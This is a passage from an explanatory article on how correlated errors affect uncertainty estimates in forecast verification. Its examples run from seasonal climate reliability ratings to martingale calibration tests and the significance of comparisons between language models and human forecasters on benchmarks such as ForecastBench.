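| Cell of 2° by 2° | 181 | 5.7% |
| Cell of 5° by 5° | 48 | 5.1% |

Larger cells should allow for more dependence and raise the bound, but the largest cells lowered it. The study attributes this to noise, since a bootstrap with only 48 units is rough and tends to understate the spread. It therefore uses the bound from the 2° cells. This seems sensible, though storms wider than 2° could still make that bound too low.

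A forecast can also belong to two groups. Fifty stations share each day's weather, but the forecasts for each station may also share a lasting bias, perhaps because the station stands in a valley. A two-way standard error allows for both by adding the variance from grouping by day to the variance from grouping by station, then subtracting the variance for single cases, which the sum counts twice. It needs many days and many stations. It also misses the correlation caused by a front that hits one station today and another tomorrow, because those two cases share neither a day nor a station.

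### Seasonal climate forecasts

Seasonal forecasts cover many places but few seasons. *Seasonal Climate Hindcast Verifications*, from IRI, a climate institute at Columbia University, pools all starting months and all tropical land grid points from 1991 to 2020 in its reliability diagrams. This gives a huge number of cases, but one strong El Niño (a warming of the tropical Pacific) can affect a large share of them at once.

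*On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts* (Weisheimer and Palmer, 2014) rated the European Centre's seasonal forecasts for 21 land regions. It used re-forecasts, which run the current model on past years, for the summers and winters of 1981 to 2010. The events were temperature or rainfall in the top or bottom third of its usual range. For each region and event, Weisheimer and Palmer fitted a straight line to the binned reliability diagram, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts.

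To find the uncertainty of the slope, they drew at random with replacement from the re-forecasts, refitted the line, and repeated this 1,000 times. The middle 75% of the slopes determined the rating:

| Rating | Slope |
|---|---|
| 5, "perfect" | Interval includes 1 and stays above 0.5 |
| 4, still very useful | Interval stays above 0.5 but excludes 1 |
| 3, marginally useful | Interval is positive but reaches below 0.5 |
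| 2, not useful | Interval includes 0 |
| 1, "dangerously useless" | Slope is negative |

The bootstrap's assumptions depend on what counts as one draw, which is not clear from their description. If each region has one average per season, a diagram contains 30 cases, and drawing cases is the same as drawing years. The method then assumes only that different years are independent. If the cases are single grid cells, drawing them separately treats neighbouring cells as independent too, and the interval is probably much too narrow.

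*Reliability of seasonal forecasts* (Langvatn 2024), a draft quality assessment that uses the same approach with a newer model, includes the code. Each region has 72 cases, from June, July and August in 24 years. The program draws them one at a time, which treats months in the same summer as independent. If errors within a summer had a correlation of 0.3, the 72 cases would carry only as much information as 45 independent ones. Drawing whole summers would account for this correlation.

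Langvatn also suggests that pooling the grid cells in a region gives more robust results because it increases the sample. Pooling does make the diagram smoother, but the data still cover only 24 summers.

An interval that is too narrow can make a rating too low or too high. Suppose the slope is 0.8 with an interval from 0.65 to 0.95, which earns a 4. If the correct interval is 1.5 times as wide, it includes 1 and the rating rises to 5, so a "perfect" rating can reflect a lack of data. If the correct interval is 2.4 times as wide, it reaches below 0.5 and the rating falls to 3.

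Weisheimer and Palmer found that 4 was the most common rating for temperature and 3 for rainfall. Forecasts of dry summers in northern Europe got a 1, which is weak evidence that dry summers there become less frequent as their forecast probability rises. If the true slope were zero, even a correct 75% interval would lie entirely below zero one time in eight, and the study produced 84 ratings for rainfall alone.

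### Repeated forecasts of one event

An election forecaster who publishes a probability every day for 100 days makes 100 forecasts of a single outcome. If the probability never changes, the 100 errors are identical and provide no more information than one.

If the forecasts change, calibration determines how strongly their errors are correlated. Suppose a forecaster who is calibrated given past information gives an event probability p₁ on Monday and p₂ on Tuesday. Monday's error equals Tuesday's error plus the revision p₂ − p₁, and Tuesday's error is uncorrelated with the revision. The correlation between the two errors is therefore the standard deviation of Tuesday's error divided by that of Monday's. If Monday's forecast is 50% and Tuesday's is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, the correlation is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, even though the forecast changes by 30 percentage points.

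For a reliability diagram, the analyst can keep one forecast per event, such as the one issued 30 days before the outcome, or treat each event as a group. Both approaches need many events.

In *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) instead test the revisions to a forecast. They call a sequence of forecasts for one outcome auto-calibrated if each forecast matches the outcome's distribution given that forecast and all earlier ones. They prove that this holds exactly when the forecasts, followed by the outcome, form a martingale. For a yes-or-no event, today's probability must then equal the expected value of tomorrow's, given the forecasts so far.

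The economist William Nordhaus had used a similar property in 1987 for single-number forecasts, whose revisions should average zero and be uncorrelated. Wilkinson and Ferro's test covers whole distributions. For forecast distributions F₁, …, Fₙ of a continuous quantity, it

1. draws a random value X from each forecast after the first;
2. evaluates the preceding forecast's distribution function at X, which gives a "synthetic PIT";
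3. computes the ordinary PIT of the last forecast from the real outcome;
4. checks whether all n values look like independent uniform numbers, for instance with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

Suppose a temperature forecast issued today is normal with mean 20 and standard deviation 3, and the forecast issued tomorrow for the same temperature is normal with mean 22 and standard deviation 2. If a draw from tomorrow's forecast is 23, the synthetic PIT is 0.84, because today's forecast puts 84% of its probability below 23. Synthetic PITs should be uniform because a coherent forecaster's current distribution is the average of the distributions that may replace it.

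In one example, a forecaster dislikes large changes and moves only halfway from the previous forecast to the best available one. The next revision is then partly predictable, so the synthetic PITs fail the condition.

Another forecaster updates the mean correctly but thinks each future shock has twice its true standard deviation. A check of the means alone would miss this error, but the synthetic PITs are not uniform. The error is harder to detect early on. When the PITs are converted to a normal scale, their variance should be 1, but it is 0.925 with ten shocks still to come and 0.25 with only one left.

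In a third example, three forecasts are not auto-calibrated, although the synthetic PITs of neighbouring forecasts are independent and uniform. Comparing the first forecast directly with the third reveals the miscalibration.

The test's main limitation is that only the last of the n values uses the outcome. Wilkinson and Ferro point out that if you replaced the outcome with an unrelated one, the other values would still be independent and uniform, and the forecasts would probably pass. The test therefore mostly checks whether the forecaster updates coherently. The paper does not apply it to real forecasts. Separate sequences can still depend on each other, as forecasts for neighbouring states in one election do.

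### Tournament questions and language-model benchmarks

Forecasting tournaments often ask several questions that depend on the same event. A ceasefire, for example, could settle one question about troop movements and another about oil prices. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that 70% of the question pairs it compared within topics were completely different and only 2% were quite similar, but even two quite different questions about nuclear oversight in Iran can depend on the same diplomatic decision.

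The significance tests in *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that compares language models with human forecasters, assume that questions are independent. The paper acknowledges that this may overstate confidence if accuracy is correlated within topics, but says the effect should be small because its questions come from diverse sources.

Diversity reduces the problem, but some questions are related by construction. According to slides presented by ForecastBench (2025), each model makes about 11,250 forecasts per question set, or 250 × (1 + 4 + 8 + 32). A question drawn from a data series, such as a share price, can require up to eight forecasts. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, eight forecasts would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

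Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of the dependence, because the same questions are hard for both. If one model were better by the same amount on every question, correlated difficulty wouldn't affect the comparison. But a model that is especially good at Middle East politics will have a larger advantage on all the related questions, which makes the comparison less certain than it would be with the same number of independent questions.

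In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record (p = 0.41 for the top system). If those tests also treat questions as independent, correcting for correlation would make it even harder to tell the two groups apart. They would remain statistically indistinguishable, but the data would be weaker evidence that they are equally good.

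A claim that one forecaster is better than another is more vulnerable to correlation between questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench entries with the market prices the forecasters had seen, resampling questions individually. On 57 resolved market questions from one round in July 2024, superforecasters' adjusted Brier score was 0.0173 better than the market's, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. That interval would reach zero if it were 10% wider, and if the questions came in groups of three, a correlation of about 0.11 within groups would widen it that much.

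When a tournament runs for several seasons, each season can serve as a group. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives the average score of a team of bots against a team of top human forecasters in each of four quarters. Negative scores mean the bots did worse.

| Quarter | Bots' score | Reported 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
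| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

Treating each quarter as a single observation gives an average of −14.5 and, with a t critical value for four groups, a 95% interval from about −22.8 to −6.1. The finding that humans led in that period therefore doesn't depend on the questions within a quarter being independent. It does assume that the quarters are roughly independent of each other, and it doesn't cover newer systems.

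Some studies resample the models instead of the questions. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) examines whether more capable language models make worse forecasts. Its 95% intervals come from resampling 26 to 29 models while holding the forecasting tasks fixed. These intervals show how much the result depends on which models were included, but not whether it would hold for other events. One set of tasks contains 60 national COVID series, all from the same pandemic.

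In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoid much of the problem by asking for forecasts about simulated worlds. They run each world 1,000 times from the same starting point and compare a forecast with the share of runs in which the event happens, so bad luck in a single run can't make many forecasts look wrong at once.

The 3,000 yes-or-no questions about a city simulator concern only 15 cities, so a model that misunderstands one city may do badly on 200 questions. Lee and colleagues resample models to compute intervals for the correlation between forecasting scores and general capability, so the intervals don't show how the correlation would change with other cities.

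The same limitation applies to their main calibration result, which comes from eight games of a strategy simulator. For outcomes 150 turns ahead, the true value should exceed a model's 75th percentile at most 25% of the time, but on average it exceeded it 55.8% of the time. The miscalibration seems real, because a simple forecast based on changes in the other games scored far better than any model. But that forecast's success also suggests the eight games developed in similar ways, so together they may provide little more evidence than one or two games would.
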